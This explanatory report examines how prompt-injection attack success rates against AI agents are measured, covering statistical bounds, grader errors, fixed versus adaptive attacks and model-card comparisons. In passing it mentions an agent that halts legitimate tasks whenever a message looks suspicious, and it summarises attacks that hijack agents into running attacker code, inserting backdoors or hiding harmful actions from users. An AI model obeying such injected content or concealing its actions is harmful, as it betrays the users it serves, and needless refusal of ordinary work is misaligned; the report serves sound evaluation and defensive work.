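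A test in which every attack fails can show how high the true success rate might plausibly be, but no finite test can show that the rate is zero. If the true share of vulnerable scenarios is *p*, the chance of finding none in *n* independent scenarios is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound, which is close to 3/*n* for reasonably large *n* (the "rule of three"). For 129 scenarios, the bound is about 2.3%. If attackers could break 2.3% of such scenarios within ten attempts, a test of this size would still find no vulnerable scenarios one time in twenty.

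With auto mode on, attackers broke 1 of the 129 scenarios for the older Opus 4.8, and the same calculation gives an upper bound of about 3.6%. The difference between zero and one broken scenario is too small to show which of the two protected models is safer in a browser.

The upper bound also depends on what counts as one trial. If a developer reports no successes in 720 attempts, each using a different scenario, the bound is about 0.4%. If the developer instead ran 72 scenarios ten times each, the repeats may add little evidence, because a model that resists an attack once will probably resist it again. Counting each scenario as one trial gives a bound of about 4%.

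These are the two extremes, since repeated runs of a scenario usually add some new information, but less than independent runs would. Survey statisticians measure this overlap with a correlation, *ρ*, which ranges from 0 (the repeats are independent) to 1 (they are identical). With ten runs per scenario, 720 attempts give as much information as roughly 720 / (1 + 9ρ) independent ones. If the correlation were 0.5, that would be about 131 attempts, and the upper bound would be about 2.3%. Developers rarely publish the correlation, but the computer-use result for Opus 5, where every success came from one scenario, suggests that it can be high. It is therefore safer to count scenarios than attempts, unless a developer gives evidence that the correlation is low.

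A small test can produce a 0% attack success rate even when the true rate is well above zero. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a 0.0% success rate for Opus 4.5 with extended thinking in a computer-use test, even after 200 attempts, and said that the model had "fully saturated this benchmark". The card doesn't give the number of scenarios, but the other 200-attempt rates in the table are all multiples of one-fourteenth, so there were probably 14. With no successes in 14 scenarios, the upper bound on the true rate is about 19%. Anthropic did not treat the problem as solved and said it would develop stronger attacks. In the July 2026 card, an attacker built with the same Gray Swan tool succeeded in 7 of 14 scenarios against Opus 4.8. The card doesn't show whether the attacker had improved or the newer model was weaker, but the earlier result did not guarantee that later models would resist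 attacks.

These bounds apply only to attacks like the ones in the test. The calculation treats the scenarios as a random sample of what an attacker might do, but testers choose them by hand. The sample doesn't cover a criminal who has a new idea or revises an attack after each failure, and running the old attacks more times wouldn't change that. The test can also overstate the risk. Anthropic points out that its automated attackers practise on the test scenarios and get many attempts, while a real attacker usually doesn't know the details of the target and risks detection with every try.

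### When the grader is wrong

The arithmetic so far depends on a correct record of which attacks succeeded. In tests with thousands of replies, the grader is usually another language model, and it makes two kinds of error. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it marks as successes, and its false negative rate (FNR) is the share of successful attacks that it misses.

The research organisation FAR.AI measured both rates for the grader behind its ranking of developers' jailbreak protections. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes a grader with three parts, each based on a small OpenAI model. One part scores how far a reply complies with the harmful request, another scores whether it is relevant, and the third scores how much of the expected harmful content it contains. A reply counts as a success only if it passes all three. Five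 members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 replies by hand. A second person independently labelled a fifth of them, and the two sets of labels largely matched.

The grader agreed with the human labels on 89.0% of the replies, but it missed 23.6% of the successful attacks (58 of 246) while wrongly flagging 2.3% of the failed ones (8 of 354). The agreement rate doesn't show this difference, and it also depends on how many successes the sample contains. In a test where 2% of attacks succeed, a grader that marked every attack as a failure would agree with humans 98% of the time but miss every successful attack.

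These error rates make it possible to estimate the true success rate. The grader's observed rate consists of the real successes that it catches plus the failures that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues write this out as an equation, which rearranges to:

true rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR)

With FAR.AI's figures, the denominator is 1 − 0.023 − 0.236, or 0.741. If the grader marks 10% of replies as successes, the estimated success rate is (0.10 − 0.023) / 0.741, or about 10.4%. The correction is small because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. Among 1,000 replies with 104 real successes, the grader would correctly flag about 79 and wrongly flag about 21 others, for a total of 100.

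For an observed rate of 2%, the estimate is (0.02 − 0.023) / 0.741, or about −0.4%. A rate can't be negative, so this result means that false alarms alone could account for everything the grader flagged. The true rate may be zero, but it may also be above 1%, because the 2.3% false positive rate is itself an estimate, with a 95% interval from 1.1% to 4.4%. At the lower end, the corrected rate would be about 1.2%. Many of the rates that developers now publish are in this range or below it, where the grader's false positive rate matters more than almost anything else. Low rates are easy to check by hand, because a 2% rate in 1,000 replies means only 20 flagged cases, and a person can read all of them.

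Missed successes matter more when rates are high. FAR.AI counts a jailbreak as universal only if it works on at least 75% of requests. At the average miss rate, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, so it wouldn't count. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that their testing may have produced more jailbreaks than the grader found, but argue that this doesn't affect the comparison between models.

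There is little evidence for that last claim. The miss rates for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3 were similar, at 24.7% and 23.0%. The validation sample contained no real successes for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, so nobody could measure how often the grader would miss one. The newest models in the ranking, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, weren't in the sample. The grader also missed a larger share of successes in biology (33.3%) than in cyber (11.4%).

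Human labels contain errors too. On the first pass, the grader appeared to make 84 errors, for a false positive rate of 2.9% and a false negative rate of 28.5%. Reviewers then relabelled those 84 replies without seeing the earlier verdicts, and agreed with the grader in 18 cases. Publishing both sets of figures was good practice, but because the reviewers checked only disagreements, the second pass could only lower the grader's measured error rates. If the grader and the first labeller had both misjudged a reply, the grader's verdict still counted as correct.

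A correction for grader error that suits one model may not suit another. Chouldechova and colleagues construct an example in which two systems have the same true success rate, 50%, and the grader is right 80% of the time on both. Because the mix of errors differs, one system appears to have a rate of 46% and the other 60%. They also cite a real case in which researchers noticed that their graders often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models. They therefore recommend that testers report the grader's performance separately for each model and, where appropriate, for each method of attack.

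Some tests can avoid the problem. In the Opus 5 browser test, a program inside each environment checks whether the forbidden action took place. In the earlier browser test on Opus 4.5, Anthropic used another Claude model as the grader. Anthropic said this grader might produce false positives but had "near-perfect recall", meaning that it missed almost no successful attacks. If so, the published rates are more likely to be too high than too low, but the card gives no error figures to support the description.

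### What to publish with a rate

A reader needs five facts to interpret an attack success rate: the unit, the attempt budget *k*, the sample size, a confidence interval, and the grader with its error rates. The sample size should include both the number of separate scenarios and the total number of attempts. Anthropic's table for the Opus 5 coding test provides the first three facts, but its account of the test doesn't include a confidence interval or the grader's error rate.

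A report can easily add a standard 95% confidence interval, which for 13 successes in 40 scenarios runs from about 20% to 48%. When Anthropic ran the same test without extended thinking, attacks succeeded in 8 of the 40 scenarios, with an interval from about 10% to 35%. The intervals overlap so much that the test gives little evidence that extended thinking makes the model easier to attack, even though 13 looks much worse than 8.

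A complete result can fit in two sentences: "Within 200 attempts per scenario, the attacker succeeded in 13 of 40 coding scenarios (32.5%; 95% interval 20% to 48%). A program checked every outcome, and a person who reviewed 100 of them found no errors." The second sentence is invented, but a developer that has done the checking could write one like it. Publishing the number of successes in each scenario would also help. Chouldechova and colleagues found that outsiders often can't repair a flawed comparison because the detailed records they would need don't exist.

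## Why can a model pass a fixed set of attacks and still be easy to break?

An attack success rate describes only the attacks that testers tried. Many published rates come from a fixed attack set, a list of attacks written in advance that testers run unchanged against every model. A model can block every attack on the list and still fail against one that isn't on it.

Suppose the developer of the email assistant collects 500 messages whose hidden instructions fooled earlier assistants, and the new assistant ignores all of them. The collection contains only attacks that people had thought of by then. If the messages are public, the developer may also have trained the assistant on them. That is sensible, because real attackers copy published attacks, but it makes the score weaker evidence of how the assistant would handle an unfamiliar message. Someone who wants the company's correspondence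 can read the same collection and try messages unlike any in it, and only one has to work.

### The average and the worst case

Let s(a) be the chance that an attack *a* succeeds against a particular model. Testing on a fixed set of attacks measures the average of s(a) over that set. A determined attacker looks for the attack with the largest s(a) among all possible attacks, including those nobody has written yet. The average can be close to zero while the largest value is close to one.

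The average result on a fixed set of attacks shows how well a model resists people who reuse known attacks, and whether a new version does better or worse than the last. The worst case is what someone could achieve by studying this particular product. Nobody can measure it exactly, because that would require trying every attack. An adaptive attack, which the attacker revises in response to the target's behavior, gives a lower bound, since the model is at least as weak as the best attack so far has shown. How close that bound is to the truth depends on the attacker's skill, time and access.

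### What changes when attackers adapt

The clearest demonstration comes from *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI systems. CAISI tested an agent running on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It used AgentDojo, a public test framework from the university ETH Zurich. In the framework's four simulated settings (an office, a travel service, the chat program Slack and a bank), an agent carries out a user's task and comes across data that contains an attack.

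This version of the model resisted the known attacks much better than the previous one, so the fixed set measured real progress. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for it. They developed the attacks on a random subset of the office tasks and tested them on the rest, so an attack couldn't score well just by fitting the tasks it was developed on. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest attack that came with AgentDojo against the same model.

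The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which suggests that an attacker may not need to know much about a victim's setup. In a separate experiment with five malicious tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80% when CAISI repeated each attack 25 times. That average weights all five tasks equally, although they ranged in severity from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program.

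CAISI used specialist attackers and tested only one model, which is now two years old, so the 81% success rate is not an estimate for other agents. But the study shows that a fixed set of attacks can understate the success rate of attacks on an agent by 70 percentage points.

In similar work, Zhan and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to eight defences against prompt injection and broke all eight, with success rates above 50%, according to *Prompt Injection Testing Without Publishing a Misuse Manual*, an article from TAIRC. The article cautions that this result applies to the systems and attacks in the study, not to every product. Even so, a company that buys a defence should ask whether its makers have let anyone who knew how it worked attack it.

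A developer has to choose and release a defence first, and an attacker can then look for a way around that particular defence. The title of an October 2025 paper that tested a larger set of defences, *The Attacker Moves Second*, refers to this problem.

A large adaptive effort, like a high attempt budget, can make models look equally weak when they are not. The TAIRC article also describes a competition that CAISI analysed in March 2026, in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model, but some models resisted substantially better than others.

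### One prompt or a whole conversation

In a conversation, an attacker can adapt from one message to the next. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) compared this kind of attack with single prompts on 15 closed models, whose weights the developers don't release. The researchers sent each model 2,006 single prompts and made 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total across the models. Both work at Cisco, a technology company that sells security products for AI systems and so benefits when customers conclude that models are unsafe on their own.

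The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against five of the models.

| Model | Single prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Nova 2 Lite (Amazon) | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off (xAI) | 34.15% | 88.30% |

Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast look equally weak against single prompts. But of all 15 models, Nova 2 Lite had the lowest attack success rate in conversations and Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 were also nearly level on single prompts, but GPT-5.4 failed more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.5 in conversations. Switching on reasoning lowered the attack success rate against Grok 4.1 Fast in conversations to 43.47%.

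The result for Nova 2 Lite is odd because extra turns should never make an attacker worse off, since the attacker could send a single prompt that works in the first turn. It probably arose because the two tests used different attacks. Cisco chose its single prompts partly for their high success rates, while the conversations followed other strategies. The study therefore doesn't isolate the effect of conversation, and Conley and Chang describe it as comparative rather than causal. It does show that a ranking based on one set of attacks may not hold for another.

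Small differences in the second column mean little because the attacks weren't independent: each model faced about 466, but they came from only about 97 conversations. Conley and Chang also tested the models without the filters and instructions that a finished product would add.

### Zero and eighty percent

In August 2026, two very different figures for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, appeared within three weeks. Claude Code edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. It normally asks the user to approve its actions, but in auto mode a classifier checks them instead. Anthropic made auto mode the default for several paid plans, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains why.

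Part of the evidence came from Trajectory Labs, the outside firm that had also attacked Opus 5's cyber safeguards. Anthropic commissioned it to test Claude Code and OpenAI's competing product, Codex. The firm wrote 72 prompt injection scenarios, which Anthropic did not see beforehand, and ran each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode, and the results for Fable 5 and Sonnet 5 were the same. The attacks succeeded in 5.83% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol in the corresponding mode of Codex.

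Trajectory Labs had optimised these attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic points out that every model in the results therefore faced attacks it hadn't seen before. This makes the comparison between products fairer. It also means the scenarios were a fixed set for Opus 5, because nobody revised an attack after it failed against Opus 5 in auto mode.

The attacks were also too weak to show how much protection auto mode adds. Without it, Anthropic's latest models had an average attack success rate of 0.09%, which left almost no successful attacks for auto mode to prevent. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to 2 successes in 2,160 attempts.

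In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (August 26, 2026), the security researcher Johann Rehberger tested whether the zero result would hold against a targeted attack. He reported that he could get Claude Code, with Opus 5 in auto mode, to run an attacker's code on the user's computer in 60% to 80% of attempts.

Rehberger's sample was small. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* (2026) says he tested three variants of the attack five times each, so 80% means four successes in five runs, with a 95% interval from about 38% to 96%. He fairly described the results as "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive". He had developed the attack until it worked, so his figure doesn't measure how often attacks on auto mode succeed in general.

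Both figures can be correct. If Trajectory Labs had included Rehberger's attack as a 73rd scenario, attackers would have broken 1 scenario in 73, or 1.4%. That is well below the upper bound of about 4% implied by no successful attacks in 72 scenarios. The attack would barely have changed the average over scenarios, even though it usually works.

The two tests also may not have measured the same thing. Willison later accepted a reader's objection that Rehberger's attack was not a classic prompt injection. The attacker arranged the model's surroundings so that its own reasonable steps caused the harm, and the model never followed malicious instructions. On that reading, the zero for prompt injection still stands, but only because the category excludes this attack. The distinction matters for labelling test results but makes little difference to the user, because the attacker's program runs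 on their computer either way.

Anthropic told Rehberger that the product was working as designed. In his paraphrase, quoted by The Next Web, the company called auto mode "a convenience feature backed by a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee". Anthropic's announcement had similarly warned that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk and that people should still review high-stakes changes. But according to Rehberger, Boris Cherny of Anthropic had also written that layered defences could reduce the success rate of unseen prompt injection attacks to approximately zero. These statements are compatible only if "approximately zero" refers to an average over attacks like those in the test, and most readers would take it as a broader claim.

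Anthropic's better argument for auto mode is that it stops more dangerous commands than users do. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, people stopped a clearly dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. This is consistent with Rehberger's finding, because auto mode can be safer than a tired user who clicks "approve" and still be open to a skilled attacker. Willison had agreed on August 8 that auto mode was better than constant approval requests, but he wanted more independent confirmation of the zero result. He and Rehberger both recommend running such agents in an isolated environment, where a successful attack can do less damage.

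### Can a developer's own attacker fill the gap?

Fixed sets are still worth running. They are cheap and repeatable, and readers can compare the scores because every model faces the same attacks. Results from adaptive attacks are harder to compare. If one team breaks a model 80% of the time and another team breaks a different model 40% of the time, the difference may come from the teams rather than the models. The TAIRC article recommends fixed sets for regression testing, to check that a new version hasn't lost protection that the old one had. A bad score is more conclusive than a good one, since anyone can copy a published attack that still works.

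An automated attacker might offer the advantages of both methods, because it can adapt to each model and testers can give it the same number of attempts every time. OpenAI built GPT-Red, a model from July 2026, for this purpose. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained it through self-play, in which GPT-Red attacked other models and earned a reward when it got them to violate higher-priority instructions. OpenAI then used the successful attacks to improve the defences of GPT-5.6. One type of attack worked more than 95% of the time against the older GPT-5.1 and less than 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

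The drop is large, but OpenAI measured it in its own test environments, after training Sol on GPT-Red's attacks. It shows that Sol learned to resist the kind of attack used in its training. In that respect the figure resembles a score on a fixed set, even though an adaptive attacker generated those attacks. It would be more informative to retrain GPT-Red against the finished Sol and measure how often its attacks succeed.

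Sol did less well against outside attacks. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes results from the Gray Swan benchmark in Anthropic's Opus 5 card. Attacks on Sol succeeded within 15 attempts in 20.0% of cases, barely below the 20.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. If training against GPT-Red had made Sol much harder to hijack in general, the improvement should have been larger. This does not prove that the training failed, because Anthropic is a competitor and GPT-5.5 may already have had some of the benefit. But Trajectory Labs also succeeded in 19.03% of its attempts on Sol when Codex ran with full access, using attacks it had optimised against a Claude model.

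A developer's own attacker can work before release, on versions of the model that outsiders never see, and at a scale no human team could match. Its main limitation is that it looks for whatever its designers reward. GPT-Red was rewarded when a model violated an instruction. If Willison is right that Opus 5 never obeyed a malicious instruction in Rehberger's attack, an attacker trained on that reward would have been unlikely to find that attack. Outsiders are useful partly because they don't share the developer's idea of what an attack looks like.

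Developers can also divide the work with an outsider, as Anthropic did with the research organisation Apollo Research before it made auto mode the default. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had got past the classifier, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier against them. Apollo then retested it on a second set that Anthropic hadn't seen. On that set, the classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. The improvement therefore carried over to attacks Anthropic hadn't worked on, though these came from the same tester. Over both sets, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that the 7% doesn't apply to ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weak points.

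## How should reports measure prompt injection in agents?

A developer that reports how often prompt injection succeeds also needs to report the test conditions. The surface attacked, the number of attempts allowed, the safeguards in place and how freely the attacker can adapt can each change the success rate by a large factor. A useful result also includes what the attacker gained and whether the agent still completed the user's task, but developers publish much less about these.

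Developers' reporting differed widely in the spring of 2026, when the technology news site VentureBeat compared four of them. Anthropic's May card for Claude Opus 4.8 covered four surfaces and showed how attack success rates rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI's April card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score for known attacks on connectors, which link a model to outside services. VentureBeat listed no injection benchmark for Google's Gemini 3 models and only AgentDojo, the public framework that CAISI had used, for Meta's open Llama models. OpenAI has since published more in its card for GPT-6 Astra.

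### Results by surface

An agent's resistance to prompt injection on one surface can be a poor guide to its resistance on another. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), no attack succeeded in a constrained coding environment, even with 200 attempts. When the model operated a desktop, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the attacker succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6% of scenarios. Anthropic's extra safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. If the test had 14 scenarios, as Anthropic's later desktop test did, the attacker succeeded in 11 scenarios without the safeguards and 8 with them.

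Anthropic's card for Opus 5 compares the model with Opus 4.8 on the same tests. In the table, the percentage is the share of attempts that succeeded, and the fraction shows how many scenarios had at least one success. All figures are for extended thinking, where the model reasons at length before it acts.

| Surface | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8, no safeguards | Opus 4.8, with safeguards | Opus 5, no safeguards | Opus 5, with safeguards |
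|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 7.03%; 23/40 | 2.09%; 15/40 | 0.56%; 13/40 | 0.18%; 4/40 |
| Desktop | 200 | 7.14%; 7/14 | 5.11%; 8/14 | 0.54%; 1/14 | 0.25%; 1/14 |
| Browser | 10 | 31.5%; 81/129 | 0.08%; 1/129 | 3.70%; 11/129 | 0%; 0/129 |

Opus 5 did better than Opus 4.8 on every surface, but the ranking of models can change from one surface to another. Without safeguards, attacks on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in 0.45% of attempts in coding, 0.82% on the desktop and 29.7% in the browser. The first two rates were close to Opus 5's, but the third was nearly as high as Opus 4.8's, so a buyer who saw only the first two would overestimate the model's robustness. Claude Sonnet 5 was more robust than Opus 5 in coding and the browser, but less robust on the desktop.

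The reasoning setting also affects the attack success rate. Turning extended thinking off raised the rate against Opus 4.8 in coding from 7.03% to 17.44% of attempts, but in the browser it lowered the rate from 31.5% to 17.8%. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference, so a customer who changes this setting shouldn't assume that the published rate still applies.

The zero for Opus 4.6 in coding doesn't show that it was more robust than Opus 5, because the newer test may have been harder and didn't include Opus 4.6. Running one older model in each new version of a test would help readers separate changes in the models from changes in the test.

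### What "before safeguards" means

VentureBeat reported that Anthropic's browser agent was hijacked 31% of the time before safeguards engaged. This is the table's 31.5% for Opus 4.8, which is the share of attempts that succeeded, about 406 of 1,290. The share of scenarios in which attackers succeeded was higher, at 81 of 129, or 63%.

Anthropic ran the browser test in Claude Cowork, one of its agent products, but turned off the product's safeguards to measure the model alone. Anthropic states that Cowork never runs that way for customers, so the 31.5% is not the rate that Cowork users faced. It is more relevant to a company that builds its own browser agent on the model and adds no safeguards.

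The 0% rate for Opus 5 in the browser applies only with auto mode on, with or without extended thinking. Cowork customers who don't use auto mode still get its probes, which screen incoming content, but Anthropic left this configuration out of the test. The rate for these customers probably lies between 0% and 3.70%, a wide range for a setting that people use.

Safeguards also work better on some surfaces than on others. For Opus 4.8, auto mode eliminated nearly all successful attacks in the browser. On the desktop, where Anthropic tested the probes alone, the probes reduced successful attacks by only about 28%, and the number of broken scenarios rose from seven to eight. A report should name the safeguards used in each test and give results for both the model without safeguards and the configurations customers can choose.

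### What "adaptive" means

Results can depend as much on whether the attacker is fixed or adaptive as on which surface is tested. Against Opus 4.8, attackers had a 5.5% chance of success within 15 attempts on a fixed benchmark, while adaptive attackers in the browser test broke 63% of scenarios within 10 attempts. The scenarios also differed, so the type of attacker may not explain the whole gap, but CAISI found a similar one between old and new attacks.

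Anthropic describes its coding, desktop and browser tests as adaptive, but the attackers adapted to different degrees. On the desktop, an automated attacker optimised its attacks against the test scenarios. In coding, the attacker practised on the same scenarios but against earlier models, and Anthropic then used it on the new ones. Opus 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 in coding could therefore come partly from an attacker tuned to the weaknesses of older models. The card doesn't list those earlier models.

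In the browser test, each environment already contained an attack supplied by professional red-teamers. It is unclear whether anyone revised an attack after it failed against Opus 5. If nobody did, the ten attempts measure how consistently the model resists known attacks, which is easier than resisting a person who keeps changing them. A developer could make this clear by stating which model the attacker practised on and whether the attacker could change approach during the test.

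### The Gray Swan benchmark

Developers' own tests are hard to compare, so a shared benchmark is valuable. Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark grew out of the public competition that CAISI analysed in March 2026. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition's 41 scenarios. Each gave an agent an ordinary task, such as checking for urgent emails, and let the attacker write part of one item that the agent would read. The attacker could see the conversation so far and knew which harmful action to make the agent take.

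In most of the scenarios (32), an attack had to pass two checks to count as a success. A program first confirmed that the agent had carried out the harmful action, and a language model then scored whether the agent's final reply hid this from the user. An attack that caused the harm but left a clue in the reply therefore counted as a failure. This makes sense for studying attacks that users won't notice, but it understates how often the agent did something harmful. A user who learns about a bank transfer after the agent has made it may still lose the money.

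Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are a poor basis for ranking models because participants chose which models to attack and, as Dziemian and colleagues note, a few skilled people strongly influenced the results. A benchmark reduces this problem by running the same successful attacks against every model.

The version in the Opus 5 card uses 28 new scenarios covering coding, desktop and tool use, all involving irreversible harms such as leaked data or unintended payments. The partners kept 1,130 of the attacks that participants found, about 40 per scenario, all of which worked well across several models. An "attempt" is therefore a try with one of these attacks, not a new round of revision. The table shows the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

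| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

A single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, a higher success rate than attackers achieved against Opus 5 with 15 attempts. The rivals' models may have had extra safeguards, while Opus 5 had none, so the comparison doesn't favour Anthropic in that respect.

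The benchmark still misses weaknesses that matter. Mythos 5 scored 2.6%, about half the rate for Opus 4.8, but the two were almost equally easy to hijack in Anthropic's browser test. The benchmark could also easily miss a weakness peculiar to one model, because the partners kept attacks that worked across several models.

Developers may also train their models on attacks similar to those used in a test. Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating laboratory the competition attacks on its own models to help make those models more robust. That is a good use of the data, but it makes later tests built from similar attacks easier for those laboratories' models.

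### The December tracker

In December 2026, Gray Swan published new prompt injection results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public collection of its safety tests. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers succeeded within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against its Gemini 4 Carbon, the two best results. The worst was 94.3%, for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

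Opus 5's 2.0% and Argon's 2.3% probably come from different tests, so they may not justify ranking Opus 5 above Argon. The card labels its benchmark as the edition from the first quarter of 2026, while Gray Swan's December 2 changelog refers to "Indirect Prompt Injection Benchmark 2.0". The ranking also suggests that the test changed. iAfrica places Anthropic's models close behind the two Gemini models, but Opus 5 would have beaten both if the test had stayed the same. The only other explanation is that the tracker left Opus 5 out.

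Such changes can affect scores a great deal. Sol's scores in Anthropic's and OpenAI's cards, which used different sets of attacks, differ by seven points, far more than the gap between Opus 5 and Argon. Readers can compare models within the tracker or within the card, but should not combine the two lists. Developers that quote a Gray Swan score should give the benchmark's version and the test date.

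The very high scores for Kimi and Nemotron are easier to interpret, because small changes to the test would not explain them. Both companies release models that customers can run on their own machines, where any added filters must come from the customer. Even so, readers need to know the number of attempts allowed. Fakti.bg gives Kimi's 64.7% without it, which makes it sound as though two attempts in three succeed. If the attacker had 15 attempts, as iAfrica reports, the success rate for a single attempt could be as low as about 7% for Kimi and would be at least 17% for Nemotron.

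### Damage and unfinished work

A success rate counts every successful attack equally, however much damage it does. In one competition scenario, the attacker wanted the agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read, so that the user would miss it. In another kind of scenario, a coding agent inserted a backdoor into the user's software. Missing a deadline can be expensive, but a backdoor in a product could expose all of its customers. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, therefore recommends looking at results for specific tasks as well as the overall rate.

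Anthropic's results for Opus 5 show that the attacker broke one desktop scenario in 14, but not whether the attack affected a calendar entry or a payment. Developers could publish the harm in each broken scenario, such as "sent private files to an outsider", without revealing how the attack worked. They could also report which harms the agent could easily undo.

How much an attacker can gain also depends on what the agent can access and do. Anthropic warns that injection is especially dangerous when an agent can both read private data and take actions, because the attacker can then use the agent to steal that data. The same hijacked model does less harm if it can read only public web pages and can't send anything.

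A low attack success rate can also hide a less useful agent. Suppose two email assistants each attempt 1,000 tasks, and every task includes one message containing an attack. The first obeys the attacker in 10 tasks and correctly completes the other 990. The second never obeys the attacker, but it stops work whenever a message looks suspicious and completes only 600 tasks. The second has the lower attack success rate, 0% against 1%, but may be the worse product for a company with a busy inbox. Anyone could also disrupt the company by sending it suspicious emails.

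The most useful single figure would be the share of tasks that the agent completed correctly without doing anything for the attacker. Task completion alone isn't enough, because a hijacked agent can also finish its work. In the competition's email scenario, a successful attack gave the user a normal-looking summary that omitted the important message. Developers should also report completion on the same tasks with the attacks removed, since safeguards can block legitimate actions. Anthropic's injection results for Opus 5 include neither figure, so readers can't tell how much useful work auto mode blocked in reaching zero successful attacks.

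### From a success rate to expected compromises

A company can turn a published rate into a rough estimate of its own exposure. Suppose its research agent reads 50 hostile pages a month, meaning pages that contain an attack aimed at agents like this one. If the agent reads each page once, then:

expected compromises per month = hostile pages read × success rate per attempt

The browser results give the following estimates. The last column uses the 95% upper bounds for the two auto mode results, counting each scenario as one trial.

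| Configuration | Success rate per attempt | Expected compromises per month | Upper estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, no safeguards | 31.5% | 15.8 | not calculated |
| Opus 5, no safeguards | 3.70% | 1.9 | not calculated |
| Opus 4.8, auto mode | 0.08% | 0.04 | 1.8 |
| Opus 5, auto mode | 0% | 0 | 1.2 |

For Opus 4.8, auto mode reduces the estimate from about four compromises a week to one every two years. But the test was too small to rule out more than one a month, even for Opus 5. The upper estimates are deliberately cautious because they assume that any attack that can succeed always does.

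This calculation should use the rate per attempt. Attackers broke 8.5% of the browser scenarios for Opus 5 without safeguards, but they had ten attempts at each. Multiplying 50 pages by 8.5% would give 4.3 compromises a month, more than twice the right figure for an agent that reads each page once.

The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- The company knows how many hostile pages its agent reads. The figure of 50 is invented, and the true number could easily be ten times higher or lower. The estimate changes in proportion.
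- The attacks on those pages are as good as the ones in the test. Professional red-teamers wrote the test attacks, so this probably overstates the risk from ordinary hostile pages. It could understate the risk from someone who targets this company.
- The agent sees every attack, as in the test. A real agent may never scroll to the hidden text.
- The company uses the same model, settings and safeguards as in the test, and its agent does similar work.

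The average holds even if the pages aren't independent, but any connection between them changes the pattern of compromises. If all 50 pages contain different attacks, Opus 5 without safeguards has about an 85% chance of at least one compromise in a month. If one attacker has instead copied the same attack onto all 50, there is about an 8.5% chance, judging by the test, that the attack can work on Opus 5 at all. If it can, it succeeds about 43% of the time, so the company can expect about 22 compromises that month. The long-run average is still 1.9 a month, but most months have no compromises and a few have many.

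Copying is a realistic concern because, as Anthropic points out, one attack on a public page can compromise any agent that reads it. A company should therefore plan for several compromises at once, even when the expected number is small. It should also multiply the expected number by the likely loss from each, since two compromises that each waste an hour of staff time may matter less than a 4% chance of losing the customer database.

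These calculations are better for comparing options than for forecasting, because the least certain input, the number of hostile pages, is the same for every model. On these figures, switching from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 without safeguards cuts the expected compromises by about 88%, whether the agent reads 5 hostile pages or 500.

### Long tasks and the customer's own tools

Most benchmark tasks are short. In the competition behind the Gray Swan benchmark, the agent began with a prepared conversation and had a single turn, in which it could use several tools. The attacker controlled part of one item and could not respond to what the agent did. Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn, because real attackers usually know less about their target. Better attackers could still exceed that bound, and it doesn't apply to an agent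 that works for hours, reads hundreds of documents and keeps notes that it later treats as trustworthy.

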